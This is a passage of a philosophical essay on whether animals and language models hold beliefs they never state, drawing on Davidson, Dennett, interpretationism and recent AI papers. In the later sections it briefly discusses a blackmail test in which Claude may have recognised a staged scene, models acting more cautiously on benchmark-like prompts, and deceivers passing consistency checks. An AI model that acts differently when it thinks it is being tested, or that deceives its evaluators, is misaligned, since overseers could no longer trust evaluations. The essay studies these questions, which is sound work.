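Davidson gave no fixed list of the beliefs someone needs to think about a tree, but they might include that trees grow, have leaves and take up water through their roots. In *Thought and Talk* he asks whether some ancient people really believed that the earth was flat. The earth is one of several large, cool bodies that circle a very hot star, and Davidson asks how sure we can be that someone who believed none of this was thinking about the earth.

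Stich accepts most of this, but he thinks the other beliefs must be ones we share, whether or not they are true. In his example, Fido sees his master bury a meaty bone and later digs at the spot. Fido knows nothing about where bones come from or what they do in a body. He would ignore the tiny bones of the middle ear, and a plastic bone coated in flavoured soya would fool him. We would not say that a person this ignorant had beliefs about bones. Even if psychologists worked out exactly which shapes, textures and molecules set off Fido's reaction, they couldn't report his belief in those terms, because Fido knows no geometry or chemistry.

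Stich thought that our ordinary idea of belief has two parts. A belief has a certain role, in that perception and inference produce it and it combines with desires to cause action, and it also has content that we can put into words. In people like us the two go together, but in animals, automata or people with a very different view of the world, a state might have the role without any content we could specify, so Stich did not conclude that Fido has no beliefs.

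Calling such states beliefs means accepting beliefs that we cannot describe as true or false, but refusing to do so means denying that a scientist of the distant future, explaining a theory utterly unlike ours, is expressing any beliefs. Stich thought our concept of belief was too loose to settle the matter. He wrote of animals and belief, "A little bit they do. And a little bit they don't," adapting a remark of his young son's.

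Starzak and Newen try to make "a little bit" more precise. They propose a minimal kind of belief, which creatures can have to varying degrees. Such a belief is a state that carries information. The creature can combine it with different desires and with other information, so it doesn't always lead to the same behaviour. It has parts, which typically stand for things such as objects and their properties. The creature can also revise it in light of new evidence.

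The piping plover, a small shorebird, does poorly by this standard. It pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators away from its nest. It can learn which people are dangerous, but it always responds to danger near the nest with the same routine. Rats do better because they can quickly learn new combinations of a kind of food, a place and a time. In a maze with eight arms, for example, they can learn that finding ordinary food in one arm in the morning means there will be chocolate in another at midday.

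The rats lack most of what we believe about chocolate. But Starzak and Newen point out that we already credit children with beliefs despite similar gaps. A three-year-old can believe that uncle Bob is coming tomorrow without being able to define "uncle". Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, takes a similar view of reasons for action. She accepts that an animal's reasons must fit together and that the animal must be able to make mistakes, but she thinks it can meet both conditions within a narrow range of situations.

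Hans-Johann Glock takes an intermediate position, that animals have thoughts, but only simple ones. Our reports of those thoughts never quite fit, because our words have connections that go beyond anything the animal can do. Couto (2022) quotes Glock as saying that Davidson's own reflections point towards such a position. That is a fair assessment of the two arguments about Malcolm's dog, which give us reason to be careful about attributing complicated beliefs to a creature that cannot speak, but don't show that it has no beliefs.

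### The concept of belief

Davidson relied more heavily on another argument, which Roskies reconstructs as follows:

1. Anything that has propositional attitudes has beliefs.
2. Anything that has beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. Anything that has the concept of belief has language.
4. So anything that has propositional attitudes has language.

The second premise means that nobody can believe that it is raining without having some idea of what believing is. Davidson thought that, because beliefs can be false, a creature could not have one unless it understood that it might be mistaken. This requires grasping the difference between how things are and how it takes them to be, which Davidson also described as having the concept of objective truth.

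Roskies argues that "concept of belief" can mean several things, and that no single meaning makes both the second and the third premise true.

Having the concept of belief could mean understanding that other people can have false beliefs. On the traditional view, children start to pass tests of this at about age four. But two- and three-year-olds already say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", so they seem to have beliefs before they have the concept. Some psychologists think infants understand false beliefs much earlier, before they can really talk. On either view, one of the premises is false, either that having beliefs requires the concept of belief or that the concept requires language.

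Having the concept of belief could instead mean only grasping the difference between appearance and reality. Davidson suggested that surprise is a sign of having the concept, because being surprised means discovering that things are not as you believed. But infants seem capable of surprise. In a 1992 experiment by Wynn, five-month-olds watched someone put a toy behind a screen and then add another. When the screen came down, they looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Monkeys also look longer at unexpected results. Davidson could object that staring at something unexpected is not the same as realising that one's belief was false. But then he would need to explain why a believer must be able to realise this, when holding a belief seems much simpler than thinking about one.

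Roskies also considers a meaning between these two, the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and others. Some animals appear to have at least a basic form of this ability. In one experiment, low-ranking chimpanzees went for food only when a dominant male could not see it. It is less clear whether any animal attributes *beliefs* to others, and doing so may well require language. But Davidson gave no good argument that a creature must attribute beliefs to others before it can have beliefs itself. According to Roskies, Davidson's case seems convincing because we read the second premise in an undemanding sense and the third in a demanding one.

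*Animal Belief (2000)* also finds Davidson's argument inadequate but defends his conclusion. It argues that believers must be able to distinguish a change in their beliefs from a change in the world, and that this requires language. A rat that learns a new route through a maze may not know whether the maze has changed or its earlier belief was wrong. But it isn't obvious why the rat would need to know this to have beliefs about where the chocolate is.

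### Triangulation

Davidson had a further reason for connecting belief with language. Suppose a child learns to say "table" when there is a table in front of her. Many things cause her to say it, including the table, the light it reflects and the stimulation of her eyes. Something must determine that her word, and any thought that goes with it, is about the table rather than one of the other causes.

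Davidson argued that it takes a second person to settle what a word is about. When a teacher teaches a child the word "table", each responds to both the table and the other person. The table is the common cause of their responses, so it is what the word is about. Davidson called this triangulation. He thought it was also the source of the idea of objective truth, because a child can learn that she might be wrong about something by comparing her beliefs with somebody else's.

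Roskies raises two problems. First, two creatures could respond to an object and to each other without speaking, for instance by hunting together, so it is unclear why triangulation should require language. Second, the child has to recognise the teacher as part of the outside world before the teacher's reactions can show her that there is an outside world to be wrong about, so her idea of an outside world cannot come from triangulation.

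Couto describes how Davidson might answer the first of these. Young vervet monkeys often give the wrong alarm call, and older monkeys appear to correct them. But Davidson held that correcting a creature's behaviour does not teach it that the behaviour was *incorrect*. He compared toilet training a child or a dog to fixing a bath so that it will not overflow. The same could be said of training a language model. When the model predicts the wrong word, an algorithm adjusts its weights, which makes the mistake less likely but need not give the model any idea that it was mistaken. This is a good reason not to treat correction as proof that a creature understands error, but it does not show that this understanding comes from language.

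Couto thinks Davidson never meant to deny that animals have beliefs. On her reading, he claimed only that we could never confirm it, because we could always explain an animal's behaviour without mentioning beliefs. This fits what he wrote about Malcolm's dog, and he conceded that his premises about the concept of belief were open to question. But the conclusion he drew from those premises is about which creatures have beliefs, not what we can confirm. As an interpretationist, Davidson also could not easily separate the beliefs a creature has from those an interpreter could justifiably attribute to it.

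### Having a language without voicing every belief

Even if we accept Davidson's conclusion, it does not rule out unstated beliefs. In *Rational Animals*, Davidson requires a thinker to have a language and to be able to express many thoughts and interpret the speech and thoughts of others, but he rejects the idea that each thought depends on a sentence that expresses it. As Roskies notes, Davidson would not deny beliefs to a person who was merely silent.

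The arguments about Malcolm's dog show why this is reasonable. A gardener might see a cat run up an oak and say nothing. She has talked about trees for years, so we have plenty of evidence that she has the other beliefs a belief about an oak requires. We also know that she can tell oaks from maples and knows which tree in the garden is the oldest. Her past remarks help us describe what she believes now, although she has not put this belief into words.

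Similarly, if models are genuine speakers, what the model writes about Russia, its language and its people in other conversations could help to justify saying that it believes the user is Russian, even though it corrected her English without mentioning where she was from. For a follower of Davidson, this omission therefore matters much less than whether the model is a speaker at all.

Language models resemble speakers in some respects. They answer questions, point out when a user has misunderstood something, and can explain what someone else probably meant. But a model trained only on text has never looked at an object with another person, so it has not triangulated as Davidson describes. A more basic doubt is whether the words it produces mean anything.

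### Whether a model's words refer to anything

Suppose ants crawling across sand happen to leave a trail in the shape of the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The trail does not refer to the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. Now suppose that Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts someone the same sentence. Luke has said something false, because Kurt Gödel proved this, not Peano. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) ask whether a model that outputs the sentence is more like the ants or like Luke.

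Mandelkern and Linzen conclude, following Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, that Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano because of the word's history, not because of what Luke knows about him. Luke picked up the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. He may have read only one sentence about Peano, and it may have been wrong. If his beliefs determined the reference, "Peano" in his message would then refer to Gödel, and the message would be true. Similarly, people who can't tell an elm from a beech can still use "elm" to talk about elms, partly because they rely on experts who know the difference.

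A model also gets its words from people who used them to refer to things. It has never met Peano or seen an elm, but neither is necessary for referring to them. Mandelkern and Linzen ask us to imagine Izzy, who has been in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and communicates only through a screen of text. If Izzy learned to write "Get me out of here!" and to hold fairly normal conversations, most people would agree that his words referred to things outside. The example shows that isolation from the world does not prevent reference. It is less helpful for deciding whether a model belongs to our linguistic community, because Izzy is human and we naturally assume that he intends to communicate.

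Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that models lack intentions. They give the example of Sita, who sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and assumes she means that. What she said still seems to be false, because she meant the animal. The history of the word cannot explain this, since "bat" has long been used for both.

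They believe something similar holds for all words, because any string of letters could have meant something else. The intention does not have to be conscious. Sita has it if a thought involving her concept of the animal leads her to say "bat". Mandelkern and Linzen allow that a speaker may need an even simpler intention, to use words as the community uses them. They leave open whether models have this intention, but warn against expecting more of models than of children.

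Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons to deny that models have such intentions. The tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens, often cuts across meaningful units and gives "bat" the same code whichever kind of bat the writer meant. Training then rewards the model only for predicting tokens. The same kind of network could learn to predict sequences of amino acids, and nothing in it would distinguish these from words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore argue that if a model has any implicit beliefs, those beliefs are about which tokens tend to occur together.

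The point about "bat" is weaker than it looks, because it applies only to the start of the process. By the later layers, the activation for "bat" also reflects the surrounding text, so it differs between a sentence about caves and one about cricket. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that an implicit intention amounts to a connection between an internal representation and behaviour. A model might therefore have such an intention if its later activations represent the animal and help cause it to produce the word "bat". Hattiangadi and Schoubye would reply that the activations represent only patterns in text, not animals. They may be right, but the way a tokeniser works does not establish this.

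Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its members produced exactly the same text as we do, a model trained on that text would end up with the same weights and give the same outputs. They use this case against the rival view that outputs have meaning because models are sensitive to whether text is intelligible. It is less of a problem for Mandelkern and Linzen, who already hold that two speakers can be alike in every relevant inner respect and still refer to different things because their words have different histories.

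Even if the outputs are meaningless, people learn a lot from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain this by saying that readers treat the text as if a competent speaker had written it. They call the result *ersatz meaning*. When a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals by mentioning bats, we assume the word means the animal because this makes the answer relevant, and we may well learn something true.

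Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, a model might not be a speaker in Davidson's sense. They distinguish whether a model's *words* refer from whether the *model* refers to anything by using them. A photocopy of a book contains meaningful words, but the photocopier has not said anything. Davidson's speaker has to express thoughts and interpret other people's, and the history of a word does not guarantee that a model using it does either.

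### What this means for content a model never outputs

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's conclusion about outputs does not by itself rule out unstated beliefs. If Davidson was wrong about animals, a model could have beliefs even though its sentences meant nothing, just as a dog can have beliefs although its barks are not sentences. But they also make a stronger claim, that models have no concepts and store no information about things in the world. If this is true, the model that corrected the letter did not believe that the user was Russian, and would not have even if it had written "You are Russian". The researcher's report that it had this belief would be meaningful but false.

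Mandelkern and Linzen's more encouraging view doesn't directly apply to this case. They explain how the word "Russian" in a model's output could refer to Russians, but here the model never output the word. An activation is not a word, and no community has ever used it to refer to anything.

Their view might extend to thought as well as speech. Once Luke has read his one sentence about Peano, he can presumably think about Peano as well as mention him, and perhaps the text that shaped a model's weights connects its activations to the world in a similar way. However, Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that most effects do not represent their causes. Text about Russians could have shaped an activation without making that activation *about* Russians, so anyone who claims that the model has an unstated belief about Russians would need to say what else is required.

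## Attributing beliefs from conduct alone

Interpretationism is the view that to have a belief is to be correctly interpretable as having it. On this view, the model believes that the user is Russian if the best interpretation of everything it does and would do includes that belief, whether or not it also has a special internal state.

Ellis's *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* distinguishes a weaker and a stronger version of this view. On the weaker version, someone has a belief if and only if an interpreter could correctly attribute it, so beliefs could still be inner states that always show in conduct. On the stronger version, having a belief consists in being interpretable in this way. Both versions allow for unstated beliefs, because conduct includes what a believer *would* do, but neither allows for a belief that would never affect what the believer does. Davidson thought that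 an interpreter who knew all of a believer's actual and potential conduct would know everything the believer thinks.

### Interpreting a stranger from scratch

Davidson asked how someone could come to understand a speaker without knowing anything in advance about the speaker's language or beliefs. He called this radical interpretation. The interpreter can observe which sentences the speaker holds true and in what circumstances. But people hold a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what they believe. If a stranger assents to "Gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past, the word might mean "rabbit", or it might mean "hare" and she is mistaking the rabbits for hares.

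As Ellis explains, Davidson's solution was to hold belief fixed while solving for meaning:

1. Assume that the speaker mostly believes what the interpreter believes about their surroundings, and reasons in much the same way.
2. Match the sentences she holds true to what is going on at the time. If she assents to "Gavagai" when there are rabbits about, take it to mean that there is a rabbit.
3. Use these sentences to work out others that are less closely tied to the surroundings.
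4. Where this would make her seem irrational, conclude that she has made a mistake.

The assumption in the first step is known as the principle of charity. Davidson adopted it because he thought we can only identify a disagreement with someone if we agree about a great deal else, not as a kindness to the speaker. In his words, "Error is what gives belief its point." The concept of belief becomes useful at the fourth step, when what the speaker holds true differs from what the interpreter takes to be true.

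David Lewis replied to Davidson in 1974 with a version that allows more evidence. In Lewis's description, which Chalmers quotes, the task is to start from all the facts about a man called Karl "as a physical system", including what happens in his brain, and work out what he believes, desires and means. Lewis admitted that nobody could do this in practice, since we don't know nearly enough about anyone's brain. Chalmers points out that we are much better placed with a language model, because its developers can record its weights, activations, inputs and outputs.

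Daniel Dennett cared more about prediction and did not share Davidson's requirement that a believer must have a language. DeVita's *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* quotes his method, which he called the intentional stance. We treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. In Dennett's view, the attributions are correct if the predictions are good enough.

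Suppose we apply these methods to the model that corrected the letter without mentioning where the user was from. Davidson's interpreter would have no sentence about the user's nationality to match to the circumstances. The model's other remarks might show what it means by "Russian", but not that it holds "The user is Russian" true. The interpreter could still use charity and ask what she herself would conclude from the letter. If the letter is unusual only in lacking articles, a sensible reader would conclude that the writer's first language probably has none. Polish and Russian both lack articles, so charity supports a less specific belief than the one the researcher reported.

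Lewis wanted to know Karl's beliefs as expressed both in Karl's language and in ours. If Karl has no words for a belief, Lewis cannot express it in Karl's language, but he still has all the physical facts about Karl. He needs a rule for inferring the belief from those facts, and a complete record of a language model's activations does not supply such a rule.

Dennett's method is the least affected when a model never states its beliefs, because it never depended on speech. We can still ask whether attributing the belief that the user is Russian helps to predict what the model will do next, such as explaining an idiom or suggesting a keyboard layout. However, "The user is Russian" and "The user grew up speaking Russian" might predict exactly the same help, and we don't have a remark from the model that could help us choose between them.

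### Working out a credence from choices

Conduct can also be evidence of how confident a believer is. Suppose a model takes a quiz in which it gains 1 point for a right answer, loses *c* points for a wrong one, and scores 0 if it abstains. It never writes down how sure it is of anything. Let *p* be its credence that its best answer to a particular question is right. If it answers, it can expect to score

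*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × *c*.

This is greater than 0 when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*), so a model maximizes its expected score by answering when its credence is above that threshold and abstaining when it is below.

We now ask the model the same question with different penalties. When *c* is 1, the threshold is 0.5, and the model answers. When *c* is 3, the threshold is 0.75, and it abstains. Its credence is therefore between 0.5 and 0.75.

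This only follows if the model cares about errors as much as the scoring says it should. If it minds them half as much, a penalty of 1 counts as 0.5 and a penalty of 3 counts as 1.5. The thresholds become 0.33 and 0.6, so the same two choices put its credence between 0.33 and 0.6. Other attitudes to error give other ranges:

| How much the model minds errors, compared with the scoring | Credence implied by answering at *c* = 1 and abstaining at *c* = 3 |
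|---|---|
| A tenth as much | 0.09 to 0.23 |
| Half as much | 0.33 to 0.6 |
| As much | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| Five times as much | 0.83 to 0.94 |

These choices are consistent with any credence except 0 and 1, given some attitude to error. Let *w* be the weight the model gives to errors, where 1 matches the penalty in the scoring. The model answers when its odds of being right, *p*/(1 − *p*), are greater than *w* × *c*. By trying more penalties, we could find exactly where it switches from answering to abstaining. But if it switches at *c* = 2, say, we learn only that its odds equal 2*w*, which doesn't determine *p* because *w* is also unknown.

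To make progress, we have to fix one of the unknowns. Ellis notes that Davidson took this strategy from the philosopher Frank Ramsey's work on decisions. For example, we could ask the model to call a fair coin toss under the same scoring. If its credence in heads is 0.5, it should stop answering when the penalty rises above 1. If it keeps answering until the penalty reaches 2, it gives errors half the weight that the scoring does, and its credence on the quiz question is between 0.33 and 0.6. This calculation relies on charity, since it assumes the model believes what we do about coins. It also assumes the model gives errors about coins and quiz questions the same weight.

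Smolin and Wilder ran a more elaborate version of this test. They described equivalent decisions in terms of a probability above which the model should act, the relative cost of two kinds of error, or a bet. For example, a bet that wins 2 points or loses 1 is worth taking if the chance of winning is above a third. The strongest model they examined in detail switched from not acting to acting close to the correct threshold under all three descriptions. Weaker models often needed a higher credence to act when the decision was described as a bet. Smolin and Wilder note that this could be because the models are averse to risk, in which case a model's credence might be the same throughout while its attitude to betting differs.

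The scale for the inferred credences came from the probabilities that the models stated when asked. The models' choices alone could have ranked the cases by likelihood, but turning that ranking into numbers would have required an assumption about the models' preferences.

### Different beliefs, different desires, same conduct

The blackmail test raises the same problem without any numbers. Claude may have refrained because it believed the scene was staged and wanted to do well in the test, or because it believed the scene was real and didn't want to blackmail anyone. Both explanations fit what it did. We have less trouble with Malcolm's dog, because we can be fairly sure it wants to catch the cat. As *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues, it is harder to attribute beliefs and intentions to language models, since we know much less about what drives them.

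Experimenters could try removing the signs that the scene was staged. If Claude then blackmailed someone, that would support the first explanation. But if it still refrained, this would not show that it had believed the original scene was real, because it might have recognised the test and been unwilling to blackmail anyone in either case.

Suppose a model diagnoses heart disease whenever a patient is over 50 and has a certain abnormality on a heart trace. The natural explanation is that it believes such patients are likely to have the disease, but it could simply like giving them that diagnosis, whether or not they are ill. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows that if we allow desires like this, we can explain any conduct without mentioning beliefs about who is ill. The paper therefore assumes that what an agent values depends only on what it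 does and whether the patient really has the disease.

With this restriction, they could test whether a model acts on the probabilities it states, without assuming anything else about its preferences. If it does, its choices should pass two tests. First, as the stated probability of disease rises, the model should shift towards actions that make more sense if the patient is ill. Second, once we know the stated probability, the model's choice should give no further information about whether the patient is actually ill. If it does, the choice reflects information that the stated probability left out.

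The researchers gave four medical tasks to GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Choices clearly shifted in the right direction in 9 of the 16 combinations of model and task, and clearly violated the requirement in only one. But in all 16, the choice provided some information that the stated probability did not. Taking the choice into account reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by about 15% on average for Llama, and by 5% to 6% for the others.

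This result may not show that models know more than they say, because the researchers asked for the probability and the decision in separate conversations. If a model's judgement varies somewhat from one conversation to the next, two judgements will usually be more informative than one, even if neither instance held anything back. Yamin and colleagues point out that passing both tests would not confirm a model's stated beliefs, only fail to refute them, and that a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could pass.

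*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, argues that there may be no unique set of beliefs and desires to attribute to an AI agent. It criticizes Chalmers's proposal for "thought logging", a system that would list a model's attitudes as they occur. An entry for a chess-playing model might record the goal of winning and a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will achieve it. According to the abstract, several incompatible lists might make equally good sense of the same agent, in which case the list we got would depend on the interpreter's choices.

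In the quiz, one log might give the model a credence of 0.7 and a normal dislike of errors, while another might give it a credence of 0.4 and half the normal dislike. Judged only by the model's choices, neither log is better. If that held for everything the model would do, Davidson would say that there is no fact about which log is right, as he did about the speaker and the hippopotamus.

This doesn't make the logs arbitrary. The points at which the model switches tell us how its odds on different questions compare, provided it treats all errors as equally bad. If it switches at a penalty of 4 on one question and 2 on another, its odds of being right are twice as high on the first, whatever the value of *w*. We can also convert one log's credences into the other's, as we can with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Such a conversion is unusual, and there is none between the two explanations of the blackmail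 test, in which Claude either believed it was being tested or didn't. If both explanations fit everything Claude would do equally well, an interpretationist has to accept that there is no fact about whether it had the belief.

According to the abstract, we must either give up interpretationism or justify stricter constraints on what counts as a good interpretation. One such constraint is that we should not attribute strange desires to a model when ordinary ones would explain its behavior. This rules out the interpretation that the model simply likes diagnosing heart disease in patients over 50. It is less useful in the blackmail test, because wanting to do well in a test and not wanting to blackmail people are both fairly ordinary desires for a model.

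### Tacit beliefs and their limits

In the 1970s, Dennett reported that a chess program's designer had criticised a rival program by saying that it "thinks it should get its queen out early". This was useful for the rival program's opponents to know, but it was not written anywhere in the program. The tendency came from the combined effect of many rules, so if the program had this belief, the belief was tacit.

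Interpretationists can easily accept beliefs like this, since they don't require each belief to have its own internal state. It is harder for them to decide where to stop attributing beliefs. Chalmers notes that a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q", for every q. A model that believes that Paris is the capital of France would then also believe that either Paris is the capital of France or the user is Russian. It would have infinitely many such beliefs, so no log could contain them all.

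Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, suggest criteria that could limit when we attribute beliefs. For interpretationists, they say, something has beliefs and desires if these explain its behaviour well. A good explanation makes accurate predictions, covers a wide range of circumstances, and is easy to use. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground is easy, but it doesn't help us predict anything, because we have no independent way of telling when the apple wants this. Saying that someone bought coffee because she wanted some does help, because we can predict that she won't want more after several cups and may want another tomorrow.

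If we already know that someone believes p, adding the belief that "p or q" does not improve these predictions and can mislead us. Suppose Anna knows only that her key is either in the drawer or in the car. If the drawer is empty, she will look in the car. Ben believes his key is in the drawer, so he would also agree that it is either in the drawer or in the car. But if he finds the drawer empty, he has no particular reason to try the car. Listing the same belief for both of them misses this difference. It is better to say that Ben believes his key is in the drawer and treat the rest as a consequence. Chalmers suggests limiting a log to active judgements or the most significant attitudes, which would also leave out most of these consequences.

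If we say a chess program believes it should bring its queen out early, we can predict its moves in many different games without reading its code. But we could predict them just as well by saying only that it tends to bring its queen out early. To justify talking about a belief, we would want to see the program use the same information in other ways, such as keeping its queen back when asked to lose.

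*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* proposes a similar test for a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog might be trying to make its owner believe something false. But if it keeps whining when the owner is plainly sceptical, it has more likely just learned that whining gets the door opened.

A model might behave more cautiously whenever a prompt resembles a benchmark. We could predict this by saying either that the model thinks it is being tested or that it is cautious with prompts in this style. Attributing the belief would explain more if the model also used the information for other purposes, such as sorting its past conversations into tests and real use when asked.

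### Whether language models have beliefs on this view

Lederman and Mahowald give an example of how belief can explain what a model does. If we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history and ask about her, it may say that she teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. We could in principle explain these answers from the model's training data and weights, but the explanation would be far too complicated to use. It is much easier to say that the model believes Lu is a professor of French history and has some general beliefs about such professors. We can use these beliefs to predict that the model will say she reads French, even if it has not yet said anything like that.

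Lederman and Mahowald also make a more unusual argument against the view that models are like libraries or photocopiers. On that view, a model passes on meaning that people have put into words, and has no beliefs, desires or intentions of its own. They think this view can account for most of what models write, including new sentences, because the words get their meaning from human writers and the model combines them in ways that reflect how people combine words intelligibly.

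Invented names are harder to explain on the view that a model's words get their reference from its training data. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, make up an unrelated name for them, and give true facts about them without revealing who they were. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played an important part in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald take the name to refer to Robespierre. If so, the name cannot have got this reference from the training data, because nobody had used it for him before. On a standard theory, a new name refers to someone because the person who introduces it *intends* to use it for them. The simplest explanation is therefore that the model intended to refer to Robespierre.

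Lederman and Mahowald argue that the name doesn't need a human's intention to refer to Robespierre, because it would still refer to him if the prompt had been produced at random. A reader's ability to learn something from the name isn't enough to make it refer, either. If a frog croaked something like "rain" only on nights before it rained, a listener could learn about the weather from it, but the frog would not have used a word for rain.

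If the argument works, the game also provides an example of an unstated belief, because the model was told not to say who Marion Starlight was. However, the clues don't single out Robespierre, since Saint-Just and Couthon also sat on the Committee of Public Safety and died with him. The model may have produced a plausible life of a revolutionary without settling on anyone. We could test this by copying the conversation many times and asking the model for the real name in each copy. If the answers differed, it would be hard to maintain that the model had meant Robespierre all along. If they agreed, the text might already have made Robespierre the obvious answer, whether or not the model had chosen him at the start.

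Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who deny that models have the intentions that meaning requires, would say that "Marion Starlight" refers to nobody. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with a compromise on which most of a model's text is meaningful but its invented names are not. The drawback is having to call apparently meaningful text meaningless. This drawback seems minor if the model never settled on a person, so the argument from Lu is probably the stronger of the two.

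Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are more cautious. They think there is strong evidence that models represent the world internally, but that beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act. Models' behaviour in games suggests that they may have such dispositions, but Goldstein and Levinstein do not consider this evidence decisive. They think the answer depends on whether what a model writes is stable enough to be best explained as an attempt to achieve goals.

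They contrast their approach with that of Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who argue more directly that models have beliefs and desires because they can answer questions and make suggestions. This argument has the advantage of not depending on any particular theory of belief. But someone who doubts that models have beliefs may also doubt that they *answer* questions, rather than produce text that we can use as an answer. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that a model has beliefs, not which ones it has when it says nothing.

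### When a model contradicts itself

If beliefs are whatever best explains conduct, a model that behaves inconsistently may not have any. Models sometimes answer a question differently when someone rewords it, or say that an event is 60% likely and then refuse a favourable bet on it. Yamin and colleagues found another inconsistency. The probability that a patient has a disease should equal the average of the probabilities of disease given each possible result of a further observation, weighted by how likely each result is. The models' stated probabilities usually departed from this rule by much more than those of a simple statistical model.

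People are inconsistent too. Lederman and Mahowald compare a model's lapses to shivering and slips of the tongue, which we explain by biology without concluding that people have no beliefs. They think it matters how common and how deep the inconsistencies are. If a model made up the claim that Lu teaches at Harvard and then said her office was in Cambridge, it would still be useful to say it believed she taught at Harvard. It would not be useful if its answers about her were wildly inconsistent. If its answers about everything were like this, an interpretationist should say that it has no beliefs at all.

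Chalmers makes a similar allowance for questions that a model answers differently depending on the prompt. He compares these cases to what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing", in which a person has no definite belief but may have different ones in different contexts.

Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that inconsistency is a much smaller problem in stronger models. They fitted a rule to two subjects and two ways of describing a decision, then used it to predict choices in a third subject under a third description. The predictions were highly accurate for the most capable models and considerably worse for weaker ones. Using two numbers for each case instead of one would have helped if a model's choices had depended on more than a single credence, but it made no detectable difference.

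These were yes-or-no questions about subjects the prompts made explicit, such as whether a patient had kidney disease. A model's belief that a conversation is a test might be less consistent, especially if the model has never had to make a decision that depends on it.

Another reply is that the contradictory answers come from different believers. Each might be a separate instance or, as Wilder suggests in a blog post, the model with a particular set of instructions. Two instances that disagree about who the werewolf is would then be no more inconsistent than two people who disagree. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) defend a version of this view in which the believer is a "virtual instance", meaning one model running in one conversation. Chalmers prefers a "thread", which can continue when a system switches models partway through a conversation.

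If each instance of a model is a separate believer, contradictions between instances are less worrying, but we also have less evidence about what any one of them believes. What the model writes in other conversations is only indirect evidence about this one. For an unstated belief, the only direct evidence may be a single conversation in which the model said nothing on the subject. Copying the conversation would help only up to a point, because each copy would become a separate instance as soon as it continued.

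### Too many believers

Interpretationism may also attribute beliefs too freely. DeVita points out that we can make sense of a robot vacuum by saying it wants to clean the flat, and of the chess computer Deep Blue by saying it knew how to play chess. He thinks such explanations may account for the machines' behaviour without being true, and that psychological words wrongly suggest the machines have states like ours.

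Lederman and Mahowald reply that being able to tell a story about something's beliefs is not enough to show that it has any. Their example is ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s. Even if it fooled someone for an hour, we could explain it better as a program that looks up stock responses, because that explanation would also predict its mistakes. A robot vacuum is harder to dismiss, because "it wants to clean the whole flat" is an easy and often accurate way to predict what it will do, and few owners could predict as much from its code. An interpretationist could say that the vacuum has beliefs of a very limited kind, or that this explanation fails in too many circumstances for it to have any. Interpretationism doesn't specify how widely an explanation must work for the beliefs to be real.

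In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers avoids the question by introducing the term "quasi-belief". A system has a quasi-belief that p if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes p. Interpretationists say the same about belief itself, but Chalmers is only defining a term. Someone who thinks that belief requires consciousness can accept that a model quasi-believes it is writing code for Linux, and use this to predict which commands it will choose. In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) finds the term useful for this reason and says that Claude seems to quasi-believe that animal welfare is important.

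DeVita complains that quasi-beliefs are hollow, since a model might have rich internal states that a description of its behaviour would miss. It might, but Chalmers does not claim that quasi-beliefs are all a model has. A greater danger is that people will start using "quasi-belief" to mean that models lack real beliefs, a question the definition leaves open.

DeVita proposes describing models without psychological terms. In place of a belief, he suggests a "B-state", which links a query to a model's stored information and then to an output with a degree of certainty. This avoids suggesting that the model has a mind like ours. But a B-state describes what happens when a model responds to a query, so it doesn't obviously cover what the model takes to be true when nobody has asked.

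A model can have quasi-beliefs it never states, because they depend on how it would behave in general. But the term doesn't solve the problems about evidence. If Claude's conduct fits both explanations of the blackmail test, it also doesn't show whether Claude *quasi*-believed that it was being tested.

The hardest case for interpretationists is a machine that the philosopher Ned Block described in 1981. It stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length and looks up the right one. No one could build it, because there are far too many possible conversations, but if it existed, it could talk just like a person. Lederman and Mahowald's reply about ELIZA would not apply, since the machine would make no revealing mistakes. It would also be far easier to predict its replies by attributing beliefs to it than by consulting its enormous table. Yet most people would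 say that it had no beliefs of its own and was only repeating what its builders had stored.

An interpretationist can insist that a machine that looks up all its replies in a stored table does have beliefs, or can add that conduct is evidence of belief only if it is produced in the right way. Language models are not such lookup tables, because their weights could not store a reply to every conversation they can handle. But if it matters how conduct is produced, we cannot settle whether a model believes that the user is Russian, or that it is being tested, without looking inside it.

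## When an internal state counts as a belief

Suppose researchers examine the model that corrected the letter and find an activation pattern that appears when a user is Russian and rarely otherwise. The pattern could be the model's belief that the user is Russian. It could also be a by-product of reading text without articles and have no effect on what the model writes. To decide what such a state represents, philosophers usually consider what information it carries and how the system uses it.

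### Information and use

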